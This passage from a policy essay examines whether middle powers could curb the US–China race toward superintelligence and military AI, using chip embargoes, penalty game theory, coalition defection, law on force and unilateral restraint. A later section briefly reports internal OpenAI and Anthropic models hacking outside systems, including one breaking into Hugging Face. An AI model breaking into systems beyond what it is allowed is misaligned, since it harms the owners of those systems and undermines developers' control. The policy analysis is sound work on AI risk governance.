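This plan is more likely to be adopted than the agreement to stop both superpowers, because every participant gets something for itself. The United Arab Emirates has already made a deal like this. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, it used its money, energy and location to win access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. In exchange it gave up much of its hope of technological independence. Leicht objects to the rival agreement mainly because governments would have to use scarce leverage for a global cause. He also expects members to have strong reasons to defect, and calls a supplier's use of its chip leverage "economically suicidal". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises middle powers against cutting valuable partnerships.

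But Forethought's plan would do little to slow military competition and might speed it up. The plan penalizes a superpower only for refusing to share, so one that races and shares faces no penalty. The threat to switch sides would give each superpower a reason to outbid the other, and comparable access for allied armed forces would spread military AI further. Forethought suggests that middle powers could use their influence to ask for a pause, but expects that the United States might refuse, since it would sacrifice a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI turned out to be low.

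### Who can stay outside a coalition

MIRI argues that a coalition to halt AI development need not include every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to them over the internet. This is its answer to a common objection to its draft treaty, that a halt will fail if any country stays out and carries on. The first article of the draft, by Scher and colleagues, would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. It would also require each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders.

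Those measures would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware. Members would also forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere, because a few experienced researchers could greatly help a small programme. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and richer members would pay more of the cost of monitoring. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its own large clusters of chips, so that it could not join, collect the benefits and then race.

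All this seems sound for a country with few chips, but it would be much harder to apply to a superpower. A coalition without the United States would leave most of the world's AI chips outside its control. MIRI does not claim otherwise, and calls the two governments "key players". *The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union's against Nazi Germany. It imagines that one superpower is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other is worried enough to hesitate. The argument therefore shows that a US–China agreement could work without every country taking part, but not that third-party states could manage without such an agreement.

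MIRI also expects an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete, which would make an embargo stronger every year. For a superpower, better algorithms could outweigh that for some time. Suppose an embargo stops all new chips and one-fifth of the original stock fails each year. Suppose also that algorithms improve at the pace cited in MIRI's draft, so that each year the same ability takes only a third as much computing. After t years, for t up to 5, the remaining chips do as much useful work as the original stock did, multiplied by

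(1 − t/5) × 3ᵗ

This is 2.4 after one year, 5.4 after two and 10.8 after three. It peaks in the fifth year and then falls to zero as the last chips fail. Progress in algorithms might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a lot before a superpower's capabilities fell in the first few years of the embargo. An embargo would still keep the superpower well below the level it could have reached with new chips, but that might not stop a superpower that was close to superintelligence from reaching it.

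### How large a penalty would have to be

The earlier payoff matrix, in which both governments race although both would prefer joint restraint, can show how much pressure a coalition would need. Let p now stand for a penalty, in points, that the coalition imposes on any government that races:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − p |
| United States races | 5 − p, 0 | 1 − p, 1 − p |

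If China races, the United States gets 0 from restraint and 1 − p from racing, where p is the penalty for racing, so restraint is better once p is above 1. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 from restraint and 5 − p from racing, so p has to be above 2. The same is true for China. With a penalty above 2, each government does best to restrain itself whatever the other does, and neither needs a promise from its rival. Third-party states that imposed such a penalty could, in principle, make a US–China agreement unnecessary.

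A penalty between 1 and 2 could do harm. If p is 1.5, each government prefers to race when the other holds back (3.5 points instead of 3) and to hold back when the other races (0 instead of −0.5). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so a coalition whose penalty falls in this range could reward the more reckless superpower with an unopposed lead.

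A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage would value racing alone at far more than 5. If it values racing alone at 20, restraint is still the best reply to a racer once p is above 1, because the payoffs against a racer haven't changed. But restraint is the best reply to a rival that restrains itself only if p is above 17, which makes 20 − p less than 3. Any penalty between 1 and 17 therefore produces a game of chicken.

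Leaders may also doubt that the coalition would carry out its threat. If they think there is a 50% chance that it will, the coalition has to double the threatened penalty, from 2 points to 4 or from 17 to 34. This doubt is the best reason to fix the penalties in advance and impose them together, as the proposed agreement would.

The penalty must also depend on what a government does. China already does without EUV machines and the best American chips, and would still do so if it stopped racing. A loss that China suffers in either case lowers all its payoffs equally, so it does not affect China's choice. To influence China, a coalition would have to promise to restore some supplies if China held back. The Dutch government would find it hard to make that promise while Washington insists on the ban, and any chips China received could strengthen its armed forces in other ways.

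### Why the pressure would have to come early

Over time, the coalition's position weakens because racing alone becomes more valuable and an embargo does less damage. Suppose the numbers in the matrix are totals for the whole contest, and an embargo lowers a racing government's total by 3 points a year until it has replaced its foreign suppliers. If that takes five years, the penalty is 15 points, which more than outweighs racing alone when that is worth 5 but not when it is worth 20. If the government has already spent three years building its own factories, only two years remain and the penalty falls to 6.

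A coalition would therefore have the best chance of success before leaders in Washington or Beijing believed that superintelligence was close, and before new factories reduced their dependence. But third-party governments have little reason to act that early, because an embargo would make them lose exports immediately to prevent something that might never happen. They would be more willing after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, but that could also persuade the superpowers that superintelligence was worth almost any sacrifice.

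The agreement's designers accept much of this. They write that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower thinks it can win everything by enduring a temporary loss, so they want governments to join early. A coalition could reduce the problem by agreeing on penalties now and tying them to events that inspectors or intelligence agencies could detect, such as a training run above a set size. Each government would then commit before it faced any losses from imposing the penalties, though it could still change its mind when the time came to impose them.

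Exporters could also preserve their leverage by limiting the equipment they sell abroad and the production they move there. Each EUV machine that ASML ships to a US factory makes Taiwan a little easier to replace, as does each plant that TSMC opens in Arizona. Taiwan's government has tried to keep TSMC's newest production methods at home for some years before the company uses them abroad, mainly to give other countries a reason to protect the island. The policy also extends the time during which an embargo would work.

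### What the pressure would miss

Most military AI, such as better targeting software, does not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The prize is therefore modest, and in the model a penalty of little more than 2 would be enough to discourage it. But the four chokepoints matter least for this kind of software, because it can run on cheap chips that China can make itself. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its revenue by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 and now has 5.4% of the world market, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These sales were mostly of ordinary chips for computers and for the parts that surround AI processors. An embargo on advanced equipment would not stop this sort of production.

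Decision support and cyber operations depend more on frontier models, but they can use models that already exist. An embargo would not stop the Pentagon from using a model already on American servers to propose targets. Armed forces would also be the last to run short of computing power, because either government could order its companies to hand over chips that now run consumer AI services. Civilians would therefore face most of the early shortages.

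An embargo on chips would have even less effect on how armed forces behave, because a government needs no more computing power to let its drones attack without approval or to give software a larger part in nuclear warnings. Third-party states could in principle impose trade penalties for such conduct, as they do for other breaches of international law. But they would first have to prove that a program, not a person, had made the decision, and a government that wanted to keep trading would have good reason to record an officer as having given the order.

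## Objections to relying on third-party states

Even if third-party states had good evidence of what a superpower had done, they would still have to be willing to punish it. Many of them want military AI themselves, most trade heavily with both superpowers, and those most important to the chip supply chain depend on American protection.

### Countries that want the weapons themselves

Autonomous weapons may appeal to middle powers even more than to superpowers. Blanchard notes that they can operate where jamming has cut the radio link, are cheap to lose and can make up for a shortage of soldiers. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in the six years to 2025, mostly because the country has fewer young men, while the threat from North Korea did not diminish.

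Europe's largest programmes are for aircraft. France, Germany and Spain have been developing the Future Combat Air System, in which a crewed fighter would fly with "remote carriers", uncrewed aircraft that carry out complex missions largely by themselves. Britain, Italy and Japan are working on a rival, the Global Combat Air Programme, which also pairs a crewed jet with uncrewed ones. According to another article by Gerald Mako, the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), both programmes include a commitment to keep humans in control.

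Smaller weapons are arriving sooner. Helsing, a Munich company, said in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. Their software can find a target again after jamming, though Helsing says a person remains responsible for critical decisions. In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised a £1 billion "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons by 2027. France set up a military AI agency in 2024 with a budget of about €300 million a year.

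Britain resisted being bound in 2026, but reports that France and Germany did too are misleading, though these programmes make them easy to believe. In September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring the CCW's draft rules ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* counts 14 NATO members in that group, which did not include Britain. A year later more than 70 states accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the campaign funder Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents (quoted in The Express Tribune, 2026).

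Britain prefers to continue the CCW discussions. Its working paper of November 2025 called them "constructive and detailed" (United Kingdom, 2025). Asked that month whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027, the Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025) replied in *Autonomous Weapons* that the CCW was the appropriate forum, partly because it works by consensus. A year later, Russia used the consensus rule to block a treaty mandate.

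France also wants any treaty to come from the CCW. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW, and Stop Killer Robots had already argued that the goal matters more than the forum. If France will accept rules only from the CCW, where Russia has a veto, its support for a treaty commits it to very little for now.

The rules that France proposes would not constrain it much either. It would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but its military probably doesn't want any weapons like that. "Partially autonomous" weapons could meet the requirement through human judgement during programming or when a commander sets the limits of a mission. Germany is stricter, and its military guidelines reject lethal systems that operate without meaningful human oversight.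 Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it defines a weapon as fully autonomous only if it lacks "context-appropriate" human involvement. The British government decides what involvement is appropriate, so it can decide that its own drones comply.

Supporters of third-party action can reply that a country may want both a weapon and a limit on it, as both governments do in the prisoner's dilemma. Some funding conditions also bind companies without a treaty. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research in the EU, will not finance lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control.

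The reply works for narrow limits, such as a ban on drones that hunt people and cannot be recalled. It does not show that middle powers would give up autonomous weapons that their armies expect to need against Russia or North Korea. The objection is also much weaker for frontier models. Few middle powers have any prospect of building superintelligence, so most of them would give up little by accepting a limit on it.

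### Picking off the members one at a time

A superpower could break a coalition without defeating all of it. It could threaten the member with the most to lose, offer another a better deal, and leave the rest wondering which of them would be next.

AI companies have already gone through something similar. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how Anthropic refused to license its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons until it could be sure they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from military contractors. The refusal did cause the Pentagon some difficulty, since it gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems and reportedly used the model in Iran within hours of the ban. But OpenAI, a competitor, signed a replacement deal on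 the day of the designation, so the refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier.

Some governments have held out against Chinese pressure. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019 without a delivery. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older chipmaking equipment. China's ambassador had warned The Hague of consequences. Days after the Dutch published their rules, Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, but both countries kept their restrictions.

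This shows that China cannot easily coerce a member into leaving a coalition that the United States supports. But the Dutch gave up less than it seems, because China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024 as Chinese chipmakers bought machines that were still legal and stocked up before the rules tightened. Nobody knows whether the Dutch would have kept the controls if ASML had lost a third of its sales.

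The Netherlands did back down in a more damaging dispute. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. Four days later China stopped exports from the factory in Guangdong that packaged most of Nexperia's chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers could not do without them, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then China had begun to let shipments through, as the White House had announced under a deal between Trump and Xi, so the United States and China had settled much of the dispute without the Dutch.

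How much defection matters depends on what the coalition withholds. If it closes its markets to a superpower's AI companies, every member that leaves reopens part of the market. Chips are different because a factory needs supplies from every stage. A superpower cut off by the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to win back or replace all four. Suppose each of them has a 90% chance of holding firm in any given year, and they decide independently. The chance that all four last five years is only

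0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

but the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.9⁵)⁴ ≈ 97%

The second figure is too optimistic, because the last country to hold out would face all the pressure that four had shared.

Members could agree to retaliate together. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, among them the Netherlands, France, Germany and Britain. The EU discussed a joint response, and he dropped the threat within days, although falling share prices and a compromise brokered through NATO probably helped. Since December 2023 the EU has also had a law that lets it answer economic coercion of one member with restrictions by all. It did not use that law in the first two years or during the Greenland dispute.

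The Europeans were defending the territory of one of their own members. Keeping them united over a training run in Texas would be harder, particularly if some governments thought the danger was exaggerated. A treaty could impose heavy penalties for leaving, but the remaining members would have to enforce them against an ally already under attack. The objection therefore stands for a coalition whose members joined for diplomatic credit. It is weaker for one whose leaders believe their own countries would not survive the race, but no such coalition exists yet.

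### What Washington can withhold

The countries with leverage over chips also have the most to fear from using it against the United States. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. Taiwan has no American bases but buys most of its weapons from the United States.

The United States can quickly use an ally's dependence to pressure it, as it did with Ukraine. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing after a public quarrel between the two presidents. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the aid resumed. Allies that are not fighting for survival could hold out longer, but they would also have less urgent reasons to defy Washington.

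The United States also has leverage over its allies through technology. Most countries' export laws apply to goods that leave their own territory. Under the American foreign direct product rule, however, a chip made in Taiwan and sold to China can need a US licence if the factory used American tools or software, as every advanced factory does. In 2020 Washington applied a version of this rule to Huawei, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The restriction required no Taiwanese law and depended little on the Taiwanese government's consent.

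Similar rules affect the other suppliers. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that need American-licensed equipment, and in 2025 the United States replaced their open-ended permissions with annual approvals. When Washington widened the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had comparable controls. It could withdraw the exemption from a country that used its controls against the United States.

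European armed forces also depend on American technology for their own software. American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and Mako reports that even Europe's flagship aircraft programmes rely heavily on American cloud infrastructure, sensor software and high-end chips. He doubts that European governments can fully enforce their standards of human control over systems that contain so much foreign technology. For example, a German officer who had to show how a targeting program ranked its suggestions might need help from an American company that considered the ranking method a trade secret.

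AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers need computing power, model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and access to advanced systems, but control none of these. It concludes that if the superpowers restrict access to their best models for security reasons, other countries will have to "pick a patron" and prove that they can protect what they receive.

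That overstates the case on computing power, since the chips come from Taiwan. The dependence is also mutual. Export rules let Washington block a foreign company's sales but not compel them. If the Netherlands refused to supply American chip factories, the United States could retaliate by withholding light sources from ASML, but then ASML could not build machines for anyone, including TSMC's plants in Arizona. ASML's mirrors and lasers come from Germany, so a European coalition would have some control over replacements. Chinese companies also publish the weights of near-frontier models, which a country can run on its own computers without an American account.

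Mutual dependence helps an ally resist an American demand, but it is a poor basis for challenging American policy. The United States and an ally such as Taiwan or South Korea could each badly damage the other's chip industry, but the ally also depends on the United States for its defence. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore be very unlikely to join an embargo on the United States over AI unless Washington had already abandoned them.

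The objection is weaker when applied to writing rules. NATO members joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions while American troops stayed in their countries, and the United States complained but did not withdraw its protection. It tolerated those treaties partly because they left its own forces free to act. It would probably also tolerate an autonomous weapons treaty with a similar exception for joint operations.

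### Which superpower would slow down more

The four main chip suppliers are all American allies or partners, and China is already cut off from some of their best products. Pressure through chips could therefore have opposite effects depending on whether it fell on both countries or, as now, on China alone.

For a rough comparison, suppose the world adds 100 units of AI computing power in a year, with 72 going to the United States and 10 to China, their average shares since 2022. Suppose also that, without foreign suppliers, China could make 4 of its 10 units and the United States 5% of its 72. These last two figures are guesses.

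| Who faces the embargo | Units added by the United States | Units added by China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| China only | 72 | 4 | 18 to 1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | about even |

An embargo on both countries would hurt the United States far more than China. The United States would keep the chips it already has, so its lead would shrink over several years, but Washington would reasonably see the policy as favoring Beijing. This is another reason to doubt that American allies would adopt it. They might adopt stricter enforcement against China instead, but that would more than double the American advantage.

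It is unclear whether a wider gap would make the race worse. A country with a comfortable lead can take time to work on safety. But a country that is falling behind may work harder, cut corners or, as Katzke and Futerman warn, attack before its rival reaches superintelligence. A closer contest is also dangerous, because neither side would dare to pause.

Neither side has shown much sign of relaxing since October 2022, when the United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China. Georgetown University researchers cited by Hiebert studied thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military had issued since that year, and found that it was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed vehicles, track ships and strike targets. In May 2024 China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Earlier funds had raised 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, so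 China was already increasing its spending before the controls, which probably accelerated that policy.

American leaders have also not used their advantage to slow down. They usually defend chip controls as a way to keep the lead, so the controls further the competition even if they slow China.

China is also less exposed to chip export controls than its dependence on foreign suppliers suggests, because it can retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are needed for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago plant for lack of magnets. The United States restricted chip-design software in May, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments. China could put the same pressure on Dutch and Japanese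 suppliers, which have less to bargain with.

Pressure could be more balanced if it did not depend on chips. The EU, for example, could set one standard of human control for every weapon it buys, whether American, Turkish or Chinese, although it buys few Chinese weapons. For the foreseeable future, then, coercion by third-party states would mostly slow China. People who want the United States to win may welcome that, but it would not make both superpowers hold back.

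### Whether there is time

A superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence may endure an embargo, as the proposal for the penalty agreement concedes. The coalition would also have to form, agree on penalties and impose them, and the target would still have its existing stock of chips.

Negotiating export controls with a third-party state can take years, even when the governments are friendly and only one company is involved. American officials began pressing the Netherlands about EUV in 2018, and the Dutch rules on older machines took effect in September 2023. The process also gave Chinese buyers months of warning, which they used to order more machines. A coalition that announces its penalties in advance to make its threat believable would likewise give the target time to stock up.

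Suppose superintelligence is T years away without an embargo, the embargo needs L years to start slowing the work, and after that the work proceeds at a fraction f of its former speed. The delay in years, as long as T is greater than L, is

(T − L) × (1/f − 1)

If an embargo takes three years to start slowing progress and then halves its speed, it would delay a superpower that is ten years from superintelligence by seven years. It would delay one that is five years away by two years, and one that is three years away not at all. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, and an embargo might slow progress by much less than half, since algorithms would keep improving.

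A two-year delay might still be very valuable, because it could make an inspected US–China agreement possible. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test a tamper-proof monitor for AI chips in about that time. But this is a case for using third-party pressure to reach such an agreement, not to replace it.

The objection also assumes that leaders have settled on what they are racing for. *AI Frontiers* finds both governments divided between a military view of the race, an economic view and a mixture of the two. The article interprets the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as taking the economic view, in which winning means selling AI to the rest of the world. As long as that view prevails, middle powers can influence a superpower through what they choose to buy, because a government that wants customers cannot ignore the threat of losing them.

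A coalition of dozens of governments would find it hard to move as quickly as a few leaders can once they are frightened. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed in under two weeks on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Much of the work was already done, because they had been discussing a test ban for years. More than 100 other states signed within months. Negotiation between the superpowers is not always faster, however. Washington and Beijing needed almost two years to get from a pledge about nuclear launch to an agreement on a hotline.

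Pressure from third-party states is likely to come too late if superintelligence is near. Targeting software and drones have no comparable deadline, because a lead of a year or two in them would not decide the competition permanently.

### Sanctions, force and the law of self-defence

In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for perhaps two years. Its leaders concluded that Japan would grow weaker every month they waited, and that December they attacked Pearl Harbor and British and Dutch territory in South-East Asia.

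The comparison with Japan is imperfect, because Japan was already at war with China and could replace the lost oil by seizing the fields of the Dutch East Indies. A superpower could not capture a working chip industry, because TSMC's factories would soon stop without foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. But it could attack to deny chips to its rival, or to punish the countries that had cut it off. If it were completely isolated economically, its leaders would, like Japan's, have a reason to act while they were still strong.

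A coalition would have to weigh the added risk of a major war against the reduced risk of an AI catastrophe. If the two would be equally bad, sanctions are worth imposing only if they lower the risk of catastrophe by more than they raise the risk of war. For example, sanctions that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% would have to add less than two percentage points to the risk of war. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone could accept a larger increase in the risk of war, because most people would survive most wars. No government can estimate either change in risk well, which favours penalties that a coalition can quickly reverse.

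Military force would be much more dangerous and much harder to justify legally. Lawyers who argue that the UN Charter's right of self-defence covers imminent attacks usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

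The threat from a training run would be unlikely to meet that test. Its developers may intend no harm, the damage could be years away, and there would usually be time to try something else. An attack to stop it would be preventive, meaning that it was aimed at a danger that might develop later. The Bush administration defended such attacks in its 2002 security strategy, but most governments reject the idea, since almost any state could use it to justify attacking a rival that was growing stronger. A UN panel on global threats advised in 2004 that states facing a danger of this kind should take their evidence to the Security Council. The Council could not act against AI development in the United States or China, however, because each could veto a resolution against itself.

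Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, claiming self-defence against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter, but Israel suffered little punishment. A state with powerful friends may therefore decide that it can accept condemnation for a similar strike. But the raid may not have achieved its purpose. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it turned a hesitant Iraqi nuclear programme into a determined and secret one. Data centres would be easier to find than centrifuges, but a government that had lost one to an air strike would probably build the next one underground.

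Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed target might still choose not to use them, as Russia did in June 2025 after Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and had little left to lose by provoking it, whereas Canada or Japan would be starting a war. Sabotage would be less provocative, and the Stuxnet malware is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. However, Iran replaced them within about a year, so a coalition would have to keep repeating the operation against some of the best-defended networks in the world.

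The law is far more favourable to economic pressure. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The embargo did break a treaty of friendship between the two countries, so members of a coalition would need to check their trade agreements with the superpowers. World Trade Organization rules allow exceptions for essential security interests in an emergency, and the United States has used them often enough that it would be awkward for it to object if the coalition did the same.

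That freedom covers a country's own trade, so the Netherlands can stop selling machines to a superpower. But if a coalition's navies stop other countries' ships from making deliveries, they are imposing a blockade, which the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition lists as an act of aggression. Complete isolation would be difficult without a blockade, because some countries would always be willing to sell.

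## Limits that need no treaty

Some limits on military AI require neither a coalition nor an agreement between the United States and China. A government can give up a weapon and hope its rival follows, or tighten its own rules. Armed forces can make their machines easier to recognise and quicker to stop. A company can refuse to sell its models for some purposes, and a superpower can threaten to wreck its rival's AI projects.

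### Giving something up first

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would abandon biological weapons whatever other countries did, and the army then destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, because they act slowly and the wind can carry them back towards the troops who release them. But they might give a poor country a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The United States therefore lost little by giving them up first, and it discouraged a technology that would have helped weaker rivals most.

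Nixon's decision prepared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, but did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up its secret programme. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run that programme, wrote that his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were only hiding their work better.

In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. A coup had just failed in Moscow, and he worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country fell apart. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. By some estimates the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons. But neither president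 offered inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping only some of its promises.

Suppose a government gains b if its rival copies such a step and loses c if the rival does not, and let r be the chance that the rival copies it. Going first pays if

r > c / (b + c)

For Nixon, c was close to zero, so even a small chance that the other side would follow was enough. In the original payoff matrix, where each government gets 1 point if both race, the United States would gain 2 points from restraint if China followed and lose 1 if it did not, so it would need a better than one-in-three chance that China would follow. China would get 5 points by racing alone and only 3 by following, so it would follow only if it cared enough about what the United States did next. In the trust dilemma, where both governments fear what they are building, China would get 3 points by following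 and 2 by racing alone, so it would have an immediate reason to follow.

The nearest equivalent to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons would be to renounce cheap autonomous weapons that hunt people. Armies have less need of these weapons, as Scharre argues, but terrorists and weak states would find them especially useful. The United States could make the promise more believable by cancelling a programme that Congress had already funded, because much of its military budget is public. China publishes far less, so the same promise from Beijing would reassure American planners less.

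In war, such restraint depends mostly on fear of reprisal, according to the Washington think tank CNAS's study of past attempts at arms control, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed prisoners who carried one. Simple rules such as "no gas" also last longer than complicated ones. Early limits on submarines and bombing collapsed once crews found them impossible to follow in combat. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people is simple, unlike China's standard of "appropriate" human involvement.

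Leaders think the loss from holding back first would be much larger with frontier models. Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Companies have paused briefly on their own. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside systems. Both paused training of new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. A pause by one developer may last long enough to fix a known fault, but a longer one risks leaving that developer behind its competitors.

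### The same evidence, separate rules

Two governments that see the same danger may write similar rules without negotiating them. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang (2025) recommends combining narrow bans, non-binding technical standards and domestic law, starting with the riskiest uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. The standards would cover how armies test their AI systems and how people supervise them.

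The United States has already adopted some limits on military AI without a treaty. A Pentagon directive from January 2023 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons before the military uses them. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement that people carry out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. China could adopt both rules on its own.

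The Center for American Progress proposes sharing the evidence directly, through a working group in which each side would explain how it tests and restricts its models. The group would start with an American technical briefing on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Helen Toner, who heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding.

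China's state broadcaster set out two conditions for such talks in an online post. Both sides would have to distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and Washington would have to show that its rules bind American companies too. The Center thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it has held back releases by OpenAI and Anthropic while exempting Chinese models that anyone can download. The first condition is harder to meet, since American officials can describe almost any Chinese advance as a security threat, and Chinese officials can dismiss almost any American worry as an attempt to hold China back.

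Some evidence may be worth giving away even if the rival offers nothing. The Center wants both countries to publish their research on alignment, which means making a model do what its developers intend. Even if only the United States published its research, Chinese companies could use the methods to make their models safer, and Americans would face less risk from those models. In the formula above, c would be negative, so going first would be worthwhile at any r. There is a Cold War precedent. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, gave a public speech describing the new electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would fit its own. It later did, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

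Parallel rules work best where a government would want the rule anyway, as with locks on its own warheads. They are much weaker where each side would gain by dropping its rule while the other kept it, because neither has promised the other anything. Civilian AI laws also tend to exclude the armed forces, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems used only for military purposes. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress. Still, parallel rules could make a treaty easier to write. China says it will negotiate on autonomous weapons only after states agree on definitions, and two armies that ran the same tests would have some of those definitions in common.

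### Marking machines and stopping them

Confidence-building measures make armed forces easier to predict without reducing their weapons. In 2014 the American and Chinese navies and 19 others adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which gives captains standard signals and phrases. Navies could extend it to autonomous craft, with a light or radio signal to identify them and rules on how closely they may approach other ships. Mercedes-Benz has permission in California and Nevada to use a similar signal on its cars, turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself.

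Whether a craft has anyone on board can matter a great deal. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump prepared to retaliate but called off the strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Clear markings would let leaders know sooner that a craft was uncrewed. They might also encourage attacks, because people are more willing to seize or destroy an empty machine. In December 2016 a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and kept it for five days. It would have been very unlikely to do that with a crewed vessel.

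Markings are useful mainly in peacetime, because a military at war would switch off its lights or put them on the wrong boats. Markings limit accidents but not the size of either fleet, so they can't replace a treaty on weapons. They may help to prepare one, because officers who have to agree on signals learn what the other side's machines can do. CNAS finds that successful arms control often builds on earlier successes, as the ban on cluster munitions built on the ban on landmines.

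Once shooting starts, the problem is speed. Scharre, interviewed by Rodriguez, compared the danger to a stock-market "flash crash". On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and began to recover after the Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Scharre fears a "flash war" in which machines escalate before people understand what is happening, and he sees no good way to call a timeout. An exchange can stop every trader at once because all their orders pass through it, but nobody has that position between two armies.

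Each army can still limit its own machines, and this may achieve more than it seems to. Suppose American systems answer each unit of fire they receive with a units of their own, and Chinese systems answer with b units. Each American volley is then ab times as large as the one before it, so the exchange dies out if

ab < 1

If each side answers every unit of fire with 1.2 units, ab, the product of the two response rates, is 1.44, and after ten rounds an American volley is about 38 times as large as the first. If the United States alone lowers its rate to 0.8, ab falls to 0.96 and the exchange slowly shrinks, even though Chinese systems have not changed. One side can therefore install a circuit breaker without an agreement. But its troops would sometimes have to take fire without answering fully, and an enemy that knew the limit could exploit it. An agreement would let the two sides share that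 burden.

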